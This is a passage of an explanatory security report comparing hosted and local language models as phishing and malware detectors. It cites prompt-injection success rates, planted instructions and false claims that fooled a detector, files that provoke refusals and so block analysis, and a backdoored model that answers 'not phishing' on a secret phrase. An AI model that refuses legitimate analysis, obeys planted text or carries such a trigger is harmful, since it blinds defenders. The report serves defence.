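Newer open-weight models are closer to hosted models in resisting prompt injection. In *AutoPI* (2026), standard injections succeeded in 10.4% of agent tasks on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on the hosted Claude Haiku 5.5. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found a success rate of 12.9% on GLM-5 and 23.2% on the older DeepSeek V3.1. The most effective prompt-based defence in that paper's comparison lowered these rates to 7.5% and 17.1%.

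An open-weight model can also resist prompt injection better than hosted ones. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested whether text placed in a robot's surroundings could change its plans. The attack succeeded in 5.0% of trials on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B, 27.0% on GPT-4o and 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though both hosted models were old by then. Hosting also does not protect a model from false claims. Choi and colleagues misled Gemini 2.5 Pro about 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs, in addition to the 30 Windows programs.

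None of these tests measures how a recent open-weight model handles pretexts on phishing pages. The closest evidence comes from a local detector whose detection rate fell from 89.5% to 52.0% when Basciano and colleagues planted instructions and false claims in its file descriptions. Adding a warning whenever a filter recognised such text lowered the rate further, to 28.0%. The filter had flagged harmless files more often than malware during training, so the classifier had learned to associate the warning with harmless files.

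Local models have an advantage against text that provokes refusals. The Shai-Hulud file, for example, triggered a refusal from Claude but not from Cohen's local copy of Qwen. The strongest hosted models are probably harder to mislead, but their guardrails can make it easier for attackers to block an analysis by triggering a refusal.

The choice between a hosted and a local model depends on the content being checked. A company that checks public web pages exposes little sensitive data by using a hosted model and benefits from its resistance to planted text. Internal mail and incident logs contain much more that a thief could use, and investigators can't wait for a provider to lift a refusal. A local model is better for these, as long as independent checks on domains, senders and signatures limit the damage when planted text misleads it.

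### Tampering with a downloaded model

A company that downloads a model has to trust its source. Hugging Face, which distributes many open-weight models, found no evidence that the attackers who broke in that July had altered its public models. The attackers got in through a malicious dataset that ran code when the platform processed it. A downloaded model can also run malicious code when it is loaded, if its files include code. A company can reduce this risk by using a format that stores only the parameters and by loading the model on a machine without internet access.

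Altered parameters are harder to detect. An attacker could train a copy of the model that answers "not phishing" whenever a page contains a secret phrase and otherwise behaves normally. Regression tests would not reveal this, because no known sample would contain the phrase. Comparing the model file's hash (a digital fingerprint) with the publisher's would show that someone had changed the file.

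Many people download copies of a model that others have compressed, and these never match the original's hash. The same is true of "abliterated" models, which *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes as modified to remove refusals. These may appeal to a security team tired of refusals, which makes them a good place to hide a secret trigger phrase. A company can avoid the risk from unknown uploaders by compressing the official version itself.

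The server running Ollama needs protection too. Ollama's interface includes commands to create, copy and delete model files, so an attacker who reached an unprotected server could replace the detector's model. Ollama can also forward requests to models in the cloud, so a company that installed it to keep mail in-house should check that nobody has configured it to do so.
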